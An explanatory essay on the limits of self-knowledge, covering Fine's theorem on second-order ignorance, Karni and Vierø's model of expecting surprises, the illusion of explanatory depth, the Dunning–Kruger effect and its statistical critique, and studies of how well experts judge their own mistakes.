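Complex systems can be worse than the tree, because each new part someone learns about may interact with every part she already knows. An engineer who knows 10 components can ask about 45 pairs of them. If she learns about 10 more, she can ask about 190 pairs, so doubling the components she knows roughly quadruples her questions. Many of the pairs won't matter, but she may not know which ones do until she has checked.

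All these pictures are about questions that a person could ask, but she also has to notice them. The law students who claimed to know invented legal concepts could have asked more questions after their course than before it, yet they apparently didn't notice that there was anything to ask.

### Expecting mistakes one cannot find

People also need to recognise that some of what they think they know is wrong, and these errors don't appear on any list of open questions. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) shows that admitting that such errors exist leads to a logical puzzle.

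An author believes each of the many claims in her book, but writes in the preface that it will inevitably contain some errors. She has good grounds for this, since readers have found mistakes in all her earlier books, and she had believed those claims too. If every claim in the new book is true, the preface is false, so her beliefs can't all be true. She can see this, yet each belief seems reasonable.

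Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to give up some of her beliefs to make the set rational, and it is hard to see which. Several philosophers have since rejected the rule that someone who rationally believes separate claims must also believe that they are all true. Others think the mistake is in the preface, and that the author shouldn't believe her book contains errors.

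The puzzle mostly disappears if we replace belief with degrees of confidence. Suppose the book has 1,000 claims, the author is 99% sure of each, and errors in different claims are independent. She should then expect about 10 errors, and the chance that the book has none is about 1 in 23,000, which is consistent with her being 99% sure of each claim.

Even if an expert defends every one of her claims, we therefore can't infer that she thinks she is infallible. She may have a good idea of how many are wrong without knowing which. This removes one argument for claim B. But an admission like the one in the preface is easy to make, and it doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether to rely on page 212.

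Makinson's author also shows a limit of claim A. She expects errors because readers and reviewers corrected her earlier books. More years of reading about her subject might have taught her a great deal without showing her that she makes mistakes. If her experience is typical, people become aware of their errors through feedback on their own claims.

### Why nobody can list their own unknown unknowns

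An author can't say which of her claims are false, since she would have corrected any she knew to be false. The philosopher Kit Fine proved something similar about ignorance in *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017).

Fine says that a person is ignorant whether something is true if she knows neither that it is true nor that it is false. She is second-order ignorant if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, describe how higher orders follow the same pattern. Fine proves that nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant.

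The proof depends on assumptions about knowledge that logicians call S4. It assumes that whatever a person knows is true, that she knows that she knows it (positive introspection), and that she knows everything that follows logically from what she knows. No human being meets the last condition, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised reasoner.

An engineer is second-order ignorant about whether a bridge's cables are corroding if she doesn't know whether she is ignorant of the answer. She can't know the answer, because then she would know that she knew it, and so would know that she wasn't ignorant. She is therefore ignorant about the cables but doesn't know that she is, which Fine calls Rumsfeld ignorance.

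If she knew she was in this state, she would know that she is ignorant of whether the cables are corroding, and also that she does not know she is ignorant of it. Whatever she knows is true, so she would both know and not know that she is ignorant. That is a contradiction, so she can't know she is in this state.

It follows that a person who is second-order ignorant also does not know whether she is, and so on through every higher order. Under Fine's assumptions, a person facing any question either knows the answer, knows that she doesn't know it, or is ignorant at every level.

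Positive introspection is the most doubtful assumption, because a quiz contestant can know an answer without being sure that she knows it. Fine shows that without this assumption, people can know about their own second-order ignorance. But the last step of the proof assumes only that what people know is true, and that someone who knows two things together also knows each of them. So even under these much weaker assumptions, the engineer can't know that she is both ignorant about the cables and unaware of her ignorance.

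Once someone asks whether cables are corroding and realises that she can't tell, the problem becomes a known unknown. Rumsfeld ignorance also includes confident mistakes, such as being sure that the Earth is closest to the Sun in the northern summer.

The list of gaps an expert can name therefore always leaves out her unknown unknowns. An expert whose list has grown from 5 items to 60 has learned something, but she can't tell from its length how much is still missing. Other people can know about gaps that she can't, because the contradiction arises only when the person who knows about the ignorance also has it. A colleague who has inspected the cables can know that the engineer hasn't thought about them.

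Fine extended his theorem to whole subjects, such as which candidates will win Senate seats, by treating each subject as a list of propositions. Under the full set of assumptions, a person can't know that there is even one item on the list about which she is second-order ignorant. He notes a parallel result for belief. The engineer can still think it 95% likely that she has overlooked something, and act accordingly.

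### Planning for the unimaginable

In earlier work, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø described people who revised their beliefs after each surprise but never expected another, however many they had already had. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) describes a person who has learned to expect surprises. She can't say what they will be, but she can include "none of the above" among the possible outcomes of her actions.

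In their example, a patient chooses between an old medicine and a new one. Each can succeed, fail, or do something that nobody has thought of, so there are nine possible combinations of outcomes. She can fully describe only the four in which each medicine either succeeds or fails. She gives each combination a probability. She also gives the unknown outcome, "none of the above", a utility, which is a number for how good or bad she expects it to be. The number is low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

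Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is choosing between an old medicine and a new one. She thinks the old one has a 60% chance of success, a 40% chance of failure and no chance of doing something unimagined. She thinks the new one has a 72% chance of success, an 18% chance of failure and a 10% chance of doing something unimagined. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unimagined outcome −2, the old medicine is worth 0.6 to her and the new one is worth 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52. She therefore takes the old one, even though she thinks the new one is more likely to work.

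Karni and Vierø point out that a person who bets on one medicine but takes the other shows an observer that she has left room for an outcome other than success or failure. If those were the only outcomes she could conceive of, she would take whichever medicine she thought more likely to succeed. Such choices are useful for judging whether an expert's modesty is real, because they show what the expert does instead of what she says about herself.

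The same approach works for ordinary oversights. A traveller choosing between a train and a plane may worry that she has forgotten an outcome she would recognise at once if someone mentioned it. Karni and Vierø treat this as similar to worrying about the unimaginable, and their method gives the forgotten outcome a probability and a utility. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) later extended the framework to problems with long time horizons.

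What should happen to her probabilities when a surprise comes? Suppose doctors discover that the new medicine sometimes damages the liver, which nobody had considered. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, the relative odds of the outcomes she could already describe stay the same. She thought success was four times as likely as failure, and she still does. But the rule leaves open how much probability remains for further surprises:

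| | Success | Failure | Liver damage | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 72% | 18% | – | 10% |
| After, expecting fewer surprises | 72% | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| After, expecting as many | 68% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| After, expecting more | 60% | 15% | 5% | 20% |

The theory allows all three responses. She may think that doctors have now found the hidden problem, or that a medicine with one hidden problem probably has others. Karni and Vierø show how to tell these reactions apart by checking whether she has become more or less willing to bet on another surprise. They don't argue that one reaction is more rational than the others.

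Discovery can make people feel more ignorant or less, and Karni and Vierø give examples of both. Each time explorers found an unsuspected region of the Earth, fewer were left to find, and people felt less ignorant. The discoveries of atoms and of the structure of DNA settled some old questions but raised so many new ones that scientists came to think they had been more ignorant than they realised.

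Claim A can also be true when people come to expect fewer surprises. The patient who expects fewer surprises has gained a known unknown, which is whether the medicine will damage her own liver, but she has also become more confident that it has no other hidden side effects. If it does have others, she is now less prepared for them. Whether her confidence is justified depends on evidence about how often such discoveries are the last, which statisticians can sometimes estimate from the surprises so far.

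Physicists may once have underestimated how much they had left to discover. Hansson and colleagues mention that Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light, is reputed to have said in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. He reportedly expected future discoveries to be found "in the sixth place of decimals". Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. In the Swedish studies, physicists and their students estimated that people now know about 40% of what there is to know about physics.

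## Why people feel they understand a system when they do not

Most people have used zippers all their lives and feel they know how one works. When asked to explain how the slider locks the teeth together, many find they know less than they thought. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you can explain how something works in more detail than you actually can. Experiments on this illusion provide some of the most direct support for claim B, that people who think they understand a system are overconfident, though most of the participants had no special training in what they were explaining.

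### Rate, explain, rate again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding). They practised on examples such as a crossbow, with sample explanations for a low, a middling and a high rating.
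2. They rated how well they understood each of 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, in which each step had to cause the next, and then rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's version, one such question was how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber. They then gave another rating.
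5. They read a short explanation by an expert and rated how well they had understood the item before reading it.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped sharply after each stage, and that participants were often shocked by how little they knew.

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson reports how far people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain how devices work. In an earlier study in her laboratory, 51 people explained five devices, and ratings fell significantly for four of them. The drop was 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener, 0.65 for piano keys, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition system. In Wilson's own first experiment, the average rating across twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40.

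That is a modest fall. The participants' first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale, so they had claimed partial rather than expert understanding, and many of them decided they had overestimated even that.

The second rating is also an opinion, so the drop doesn't prove that the first rating was too high. A participant embarrassed by a poor explanation might overcorrect. Wilson has some evidence that the drop reflects real gaps, because people who gave better explanations lowered their ratings less. Her assistants counted the causal links in each explanation (statements that one part acts on another), and participants estimated what percentage of the possible information they had produced. The drop was about 0.08 points smaller for each extra link and about 0.36 points smaller for each extra 10 percentage points.

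### Why mechanisms and not capital cities

Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller drop for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for narratives, such as the plots of films. They found no drop for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. They concluded that the illusion is not just general overconfidence. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) describe the same contrast in adults and study the illusion in children as young as kindergarten age.

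People can tell in a second whether they know the capital of Peru, because either a name comes to mind or it doesn't, but checking whether they can explain how a zipper works takes longer. Keil suggested that people seldom know in advance what a complete explanation would look like, so they don't notice that theirs would be incomplete. They also rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from. They get more feedback on tasks such as cooking pasta, which most people have done many times and can judge by tasting the result.

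People can also misjudge their factual knowledge, as did the Americans who were confidently wrong about when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure wouldn't have exposed their mistake, because it catches people who run out of things to say, and these people had an answer ready. For the same reason, someone with a detailed but false theory of how zippers work could write a fluent explanation and leave her rating unchanged. Experts can usually say a lot about their subject, so a small drop in an expert's rating would be weak evidence that she understands it.

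The contrast between mechanisms and facts gives some support to claim C, that complexity makes overconfidence worse. But a list of capitals isn't a system, so a better test would compare simple mechanisms with complicated ones. Wilson's figures fit claim C, since the can opener had the smallest drop and the ignition system the largest, but four devices are too few to establish a pattern.

### Where the feeling comes from

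People may mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Everyone knows that a zipper joins two pieces of cloth, and someone asked how well she understands zippers may be thinking of that. English adds to the confusion because "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use this?" In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a person trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker asks this question to learn which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry music.

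Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested whether people overrate their understanding partly because they misunderstand the question. They asked some of 83 undergraduates how well they understood various objects in general, as Rozenblit and Keil had done, and asked the others how well they understood the objects' physical and mechanical workings. All of them then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. The more specific question reduced the illusion of understanding for the zipper and eliminated it for the pump, so part of the illusion seems to come from misunderstanding what the researcher is asking.

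The two psychologists also suspected that people know more than their explanations contain. To draw out this knowledge, they asked some students to first list similar objects and say how these differed from the zipper or the pump. The explanations stayed shallow and the illusion grew. Thinking about an object for longer can evidently make people feel they understand it without helping them explain it.

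Seeing a system's parts can also make people overestimate how well they understand it. A cyclist looking at her bicycle can trace how the pedals turn the back wheel, so she doesn't need to remember it, and she may mistake what she can see for what she knows. She may also forget about parts she can't see, such as those inside the hub. Visible parts can't be the whole explanation, though, because researchers have also found the illusion for tax policy, which has no visible parts. Keil proposed that people also confuse levels of detail. Someone who learns that brakes slow a car by pressing pads against a disc has a real insight, but may wrongly feel that she also understands how the brake fluid transmits the force.

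*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes several other proposed causes. People who think about an object abstractly may miss gaps in their knowledge that they would notice if they pictured it in detail. People also overestimate their knowledge more when they feel they ought to know about a subject. In one comparison, people considered inflation more desirable to understand than the stock market, and they overestimated their knowledge of inflation more.

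Another theory is that people treat information they could look up as information they have. Most people would say they know that humans need oxygen, but most cannot explain why and rely on others for that knowledge. Wilson reports that Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this theory in 2016 with made-up phenomena, which participants could not have known anything about. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible.

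Relying on other people's knowledge is necessary and usually sensible. It becomes a problem when a person has to act before she can ask anyone, or when the people she relies on don't have the knowledge either. For example, two engineers who each wrote half of a system may each feel they understand the whole because of what the other knows, even though neither does.

Wilson also mentions a statistical explanation, regression to the mean, but it can't by itself explain why the average rating falls in these experiments. If ratings contain random errors, someone who gives an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if she has learned nothing about herself. But someone who gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one, so the average should stay about the same.

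### Explaining a zipper and doubting the snow

Psychologists usually assume that explaining how a zipper works lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because they discover gaps in what they know about zippers. If so, explaining a zipper shouldn't affect their ratings of anything else. Meyers and colleagues tested this in three experiments that they preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

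In the first study, 240 online participants rated their understanding of six devices: a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each participant then explained one device and rated all six again. Ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the other five.

The second experiment, with 327 participants, added a group who explained nothing and instead typed out a description of a bedroom. The third, with 264, replaced four of the devices with subjects of quite different kinds: snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. The average falls, in points on the 7-point scale, were:

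| | Item explained | Items not explained | All items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Experiment 2 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had explained how a zipper works became less sure that they understood snow. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer raised their rating of how well they understood speedometers and lowered their ratings for everything else. But the pattern varied between items, so Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of other things more than their rating of the thing they explained.

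Ratings also fell in the group who copied a text, though they had explained nothing, so some of the usual drop comes from answering the same question twice. Perhaps people assume that a researcher who repeats a question thinks their first answer was too generous. In the second experiment, the copying group's ratings fell about half as much as ratings for the explained item, and the difference was barely significant. In the third, they fell about 70% as much. Older experiments without such a group probably overstated the effect of explaining.

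The results also bear on whether people misunderstand the question. In the second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told participants before both ratings that "understanding" meant being able to say how each step causes the next. The rating for the explained device still fell by 0.36 points, nearly as much as in the first experiment, which had no such instruction. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had found that a clearer question shrank the illusion considerably. The studies used different devices and participants, so it remains uncertain how much of the illusion a clear question removes.

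One reason to doubt the result is that more people finished the copying task than the explaining task. Some who found explaining difficult may have given up, and those who stayed may have been unusually reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where the imbalance was greater. Wilson objects that participants made all their second ratings on one page, which may have encouraged them to adjust all the ratings together.

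Wilson avoided that problem and still found the effect. She asked students to explain six of twelve devices and to rate all twelve again, one at a time. Ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. This may be because students always rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling with six explanations. In a second experiment, part of the reduction lasted a week, and it extended to devices the students had not seen before.

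The standard account does not explain this, because failing to explain a zipper can't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may have a separate illusion about each subject, but take one failure as a sign that they know less about other subjects too. Alternatively, people may have only one illusion, general overconfidence, which any failure weakens. Meyers and colleagues suggest using procedures to test which account is right. People don't lower their rating of how well they understand making chocolate chip cookies after explaining how to do it, so if explaining a zipper did lower that rating, the result would favour general overconfidence.

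On either account, a person can become more modest without discovering which things she doesn't understand. If she lowers all her ratings of her own understanding by half a point, their calibration may improve, but their resolution (how well they separate what she understands from what she doesn't) stays the same. An engineer who has just failed to explain one component will probably be humbler about the whole plant. This may make her more careful, but she still won't know where to look for a fault.

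### Whether people who see their ignorance change their minds

In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) asked people to explain how political policies would produce their effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and became less extreme in their opinions about the policies. People who instead listed reasons for their opinions did not become more moderate.

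Many readers hoped that asking people to explain policies would be a simple way to calm political arguments. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) reported three preregistered attempts to repeat the experiments closely in *Asking people to explain complex policies does not increase political moderation*. Participants said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

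The original effect may also depend on the issue. Explaining a policy can reduce people's rated understanding of it and the extremity of their views when they judge it by its consequences, but not when it touches on a protected value, one they refuse to trade for anything else. Someone who thinks a practice is simply wrong has no reason to change her mind when she finds that she can't describe its economic effects.

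The drop in rated understanding is therefore the part of the result that has held up best. People can recognise that they don't understand something without changing what they want to do about it, so an expert who admits a gap in their understanding may go ahead with the same plan.

Failing to explain something can, however, change whom people listen to. In earlier experiments that Meyers and colleagues describe, people tried to explain an economic issue and then learned what either professional economists or members of the public thought about it. After failing to explain the issue, they revised their opinions more towards the economists than towards the public. The same happened if they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. This is helpful if the economists are right, but people who notice their own ignorance may also put more trust in experts who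 overrate themselves.

### Graduates and their own subjects

People with training can also overestimate how well they can explain things. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) tested trained people and found that those with more expertise were more confident in their ability to explain things, but were surprised by their limits once they had written full explanations.

People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain subjects they had picked up without formal study, but they overrated their ability to explain topics related to what they had studied intensively. Fisher and Keil attribute this to graduates not realising how much detail they had forgotten.

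A biology graduate may remember that photosynthesis made sense to her and that she passed an exam on it, long after she has forgotten the steps. The memory is accurate, but it misleads her into thinking she still understands photosynthesis. Someone who never studied biology has no such memory.

This qualifies claim A, that learning reveals gaps, because people can fail to notice how much they have forgotten of what they learned years ago. It is weaker evidence about working experts. If forgetting causes the illusion, a scientist who studies photosynthesis every day should overrate her understanding of it less than a graduate who has not thought about it for ten years. The scientist may still overrate her understanding of the parts of biology that she learned once and never used.

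### Whether scientists have the same illusion

Petri Ylikoski, a philosopher of science, argues that experts underestimate how much they do not know about complex systems. He separates understanding, which is an ability, from the sense of understanding, which is a feeling. Someone who understands a phenomenon can say what would happen if things were different, and can show it by predicting, intervening or explaining. The feeling is useful because it helps people judge when they can stop looking for more information, but it can come too early.

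Scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and Ylikoski thinks their work gives them little practice at judging explanations. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Researchers studying an unsolved problem also have no correct answer to check their explanations against, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants could compare their explanation of a zipper with an expert's.

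Division of labour also makes understanding harder to judge. A climate scientist who relies on an oceanographer's model can't use her own feeling of understanding to judge whether he understands the ocean. She has to rely on his reputation and his word, and he has reasons to sound confident. Ylikoski argues that if many specialists judge one another this way, they may overestimate how much their community as a whole understands.

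He lists seven possible sources of the illusion in science. One is that familiar things don't seem puzzling, so scientists may assume they understand whatever behaves as expected. Another is that a theory can take years to master, and someone who has done so may confuse understanding the theory with understanding what it describes. An economist may know exactly what follows from her model of a recession and still be unable to say why the last one happened. People can also understand theories they know to be false.

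Ylikoski argues for these proposals but calls them hypotheses that others could test, and he allows that some of the seven might lead scientists to underestimate how much they understand.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They think successful predictions make this worse, because a model that predicts well seems to explain well too. For example, in the 1690s someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was most likely. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems.

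They also describe how hard it is to understand even simple statistics. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole, French-speaking families had fewer (1.85 against 1.95). All of these averages are correct. The national result is reversed because families in Quebec were smaller whatever their language, and 85% of French-speaking families lived there, compared with 6% of English-speaking ones. Someone who could calculate every average might still draw the wrong conclusion from the national figures.

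Such examples show that understanding is difficult, but claim B needs evidence that scientists overrate their own understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues rely largely on historical cases and their own experience with researchers. They say that researchers overestimate how well they understand regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. They have not measured how common this illusion is among scientists.

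One of their examples suggests instead that some experts recognize the limits of their understanding. Some aircraft wing designers admit that they can't fully explain why their mathematical models work, while other experts reply that physicists have long had the relevant equations. Meanwhile, manufacturers test new wings in wind tunnels before putting them on aircraft, which is sensible if they suspect that their understanding is incomplete.

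Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that scientists' explanations may have gaps much like a layperson's, and points out that science succeeds anyway. That success is a good reason to trust scientists more than their individual understanding would justify. A scientist who overrates her understanding may still reach reliable conclusions if her colleagues check them and her predictions face tests they could fail. Without such tests, her feeling that she understands deserves much less trust.

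### Working with an AI assistant

If people mistake information they could look up for knowledge they already have, AI assistants may strengthen the illusion. People who use a search engine have to read pages and put the information together, but an assistant gives them a finished explanation that they may feel they could have written themselves.

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of whether people can tell how well they have done when AI helps them. In the first study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A second study, with 452 people, had similar results.

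The participants overestimated their scores, which differs from the illusion of explanatory depth because nobody asked them to explain their answers. Some of this overestimation would probably have occurred without AI, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests. But the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most on this task, and that pattern disappeared when people used AI.

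Fernandes and colleagues found that participants with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance with AI's help less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves.

The measure of AI literacy also relied on people's ratings of their own abilities. Someone who thinks highly of herself might overestimate both her knowledge of AI and her score on the logic problems. Daily users of AI in the Rutgers survey showed a similar mismatch between their confidence and their quiz scores. Researchers could find out whether real knowledge of AI has the same effect by testing people instead of asking them to rate themselves.

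## How well experts judge the limits of their own knowledge

On most tests, the people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Much of the effect is a statistical artefact, so we have to test experts directly. People often cite it in favour of experts because, if ignorance causes overconfidence, the people who know most should also be the best judges of what they don't know. Claim B, that people who think they understand a system are overconfident, would then be true mainly of amateurs.

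### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested people on humour, logic and grammar in four studies and asked them to rank themselves against their peers. People in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

In the humour study, 65 Cornell University students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Eight comedians rated the jokes, but the researchers dropped one whose ratings didn't match the others', so even the experts disagreed about how funny the jokes were. The 16 students with the lowest scores were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low.

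Kruger and Dunning attributed this to a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, makes mistakes and, for the same reason, can't see them. If so, teaching people a skill should help them notice how badly they had been doing. They trained some participants in logic and found that the training helped them recognise their limitations, which supports claim A, that learning reveals gaps.

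### How subtraction produces the pattern

Suppose that four groups of people take a test and nobody has any idea how well they did. Everyone guesses 70%.

| Group | Actual score | Self-rating | Self-rating minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 30% | 70% | +40 |
| Below average | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| Above average | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Strongest | 90% | 70% | −20 |

None of the four groups has any insight into its own performance, although the weakest seems to greatly overrate itself and the above-average group seems to judge itself perfectly. The pattern appears because the researcher uses the test score twice, once to sort people into groups and once to subtract from their self-ratings, so a low score automatically produces a large overestimate.

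Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that when self-ratings only loosely follow ability, people with extreme scores will nearly always rate themselves less extremely. They replied that if this were the whole explanation, the top quarter should have been as far off as the bottom quarter, and it wasn't. But the errors in the invented example are also unequal, at 20 points for the strongest group and 40 for the weakest, because everyone's guess is above the average score of 60%.

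The students in the humour study also rated themselves above average, at the 66th percentile overall. If every student had given that answer, the bottom quarter would have overestimated their rank by 54 points. They overestimated it by 46, so they had only a little insight. The ends of the scale add to the problem, since someone at the 2nd percentile has almost no room to rank himself too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) built a model of the pattern around such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

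McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe a real case that almost exactly matches the table. Other researchers gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid-19 and asked them to rate their own knowledge out of 10. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves about 7. The visitors also said how certain they were of each answer, and the weakest performers were much less certain than the strongest.

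*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), by some of the same psychologists, had tried to remove the arithmetic problem by measuring people's skill on one set of trials and calculating their errors on another. The weakest performers still overestimated themselves the most, but the researchers attributed this almost entirely to the test scores rather than to differences in self-knowledge. The argument isn't quite over, because in *Unskilled and unaware* (2024), low performers whose estimates of themselves were further off said they were surer of them.

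### Confidence in single answers

Asking people how confident they are in each answer is safer than asking them to guess their total score. McIntosh and colleagues asked for confidence in each answer in a January 2022 study of 537 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population in sex, age and ethnicity. Participants judged whether 30 statements about viruses and probability, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses", were true or false. After each judgement, they rated their confidence from 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("very confident").

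People who get more answers wrong tend to have lower average confidence simply because they guess more often. To allow for this, the researchers averaged each person's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers separately, then took the midpoint of the two. This midpoint rose with knowledge, with a correlation of 0.26 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The fitted line ran from 2.0 for the lowest score in the sample (28%) to 2.7 for the highest (97%).

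The people who knew least were also the least confident, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People who knew more were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When people were wrong, their confidence was about the same whatever their level of knowledge.

McIntosh and colleagues showed that ignorance doesn't make people surer of themselves than knowledge does, but they didn't measure calibration, which matters for claim B. "Mostly confident" is not a percentage, so we can't compare it with the share of answers that were right. A person who knows little could be less confident than someone who knows more and still be too confident.

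They also found that people who were more sceptical about Covid-19 measures and vaccines were slightly less confident in their answers, with a correlation of −0.12. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Light and colleagues that the strongest opponents of scientific consensus think they understand the most. Only 21 people in the British sample leaned towards scepticism, so the result may not hold for the most extreme opponents. Still, the evidence that people who doubt experts overestimate their own knowledge is weaker than it seemed.

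### Resolution and separation

Resolution is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. If it rains on 30% of days and she forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, her forecasts are calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Researchers measure resolution in at least two ways, which can give different results.

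Suppose an engineer answers 100 questions. She says she is 90% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 45 of them right. She says she is 60% sure of each of the other 50 and gets 30 right. Her calibration is perfect, and she gets 75% right overall.

**Murphy's resolution**, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is larger the more the share of right answers varies between her confidence levels. For each level, we take the difference between the share right at that level and the share right overall, square it, and average the squares, weighting each level by its number of answers:

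(50 × (0.90 − 0.75)² + 50 × (0.60 − 0.75)²) / 100 = 0.0225

If she had given one level of confidence to all her right answers and another to all her wrong ones, her result would have been 0.1875, the highest possible. Her actual result was 12% of that.

**Yates' separation** is her average confidence when she is right minus her average confidence when she is wrong. These averages are 78% and 66%, so her separation is 12 points.

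Suppose an expert keeps the same answers but changes her stated confidence from 90% to 99% and from 60% to 51%. Her separation rises from 12 points to about 19, although she is no better at telling her knowledge from her guesses. Murphy's resolution stays the same because it depends on how she sorted her answers, not on the numbers she attached to them.

### When experts are wrong

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, used both measures to compare experts with other people in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. They identified experts by title or degree and found the nonexperts online, according to Dinerstein (2024) in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*. Everyone answered questions about the field and rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

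One investment question was how much of your own money is left if you buy $1,000 of stock on margin, with $500 of your own and $500 borrowed, and sell after the stock falls by half. Nothing is left, because the $500 from the sale goes to the lender. One statistics question was whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. That is a very common misreading of the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true.

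The experts were less overconfident than the nonexperts overall, and they were more confident in their correct answers. But their resolution on Murphy's measure was low, similar to the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers. Defining experts by years of experience instead of title made no difference. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise makes people more certain of what they know but "conceals awareness of what one does not know".

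This is some of the best direct evidence on claim B, but experts' high confidence in their wrong answers doesn't prove that they are overconfident. Imagine an expert who is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, and a layperson who is 60% sure of each and gets 60 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the expert is 90% sure of her 10 wrong answers, while the layperson is only 60% sure of his 40. An expert who knows more should be more confident, and unless she is also better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones, she will be more confident in her mistakes.

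This matters to people who rely on experts. Someone who consults the imaginary expert will hear fewer mistakes but won't be able to tell from her tone when she is making one.

When Han and Dunning adjusted for how hard the questions were, Dinerstein reports, the experts' better calibration disappeared and they showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". People are more prone to overconfidence on hard questions, and any quiz about a field is easier for the experts in it. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, likewise explains that experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

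Experts can be less overconfident than laypeople overall but more overconfident on questions that are equally hard for each group. In a hypothetical quiz, experts get 80% of the questions right and are 85% sure of their answers on average, while laypeople get 55% right and are 70% sure. The experts are overconfident by 5 points and the laypeople by 15. But on the hardest questions, where the experts also get only 55% right, they might still be 77% sure, which would make them overconfident by 22 points.

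The fair comparison depends on what we want from an expert. A patient with an ordinary complaint cares how well her doctor is calibrated on ordinary complaints, so the adjustment is irrelevant to her, but a patient with a puzzling illness should worry about the adjusted result. That result also deserves some caution, because questions that half the experts in a field get wrong may be unusual in other ways. For example, they may involve a mistake that many textbooks repeat.

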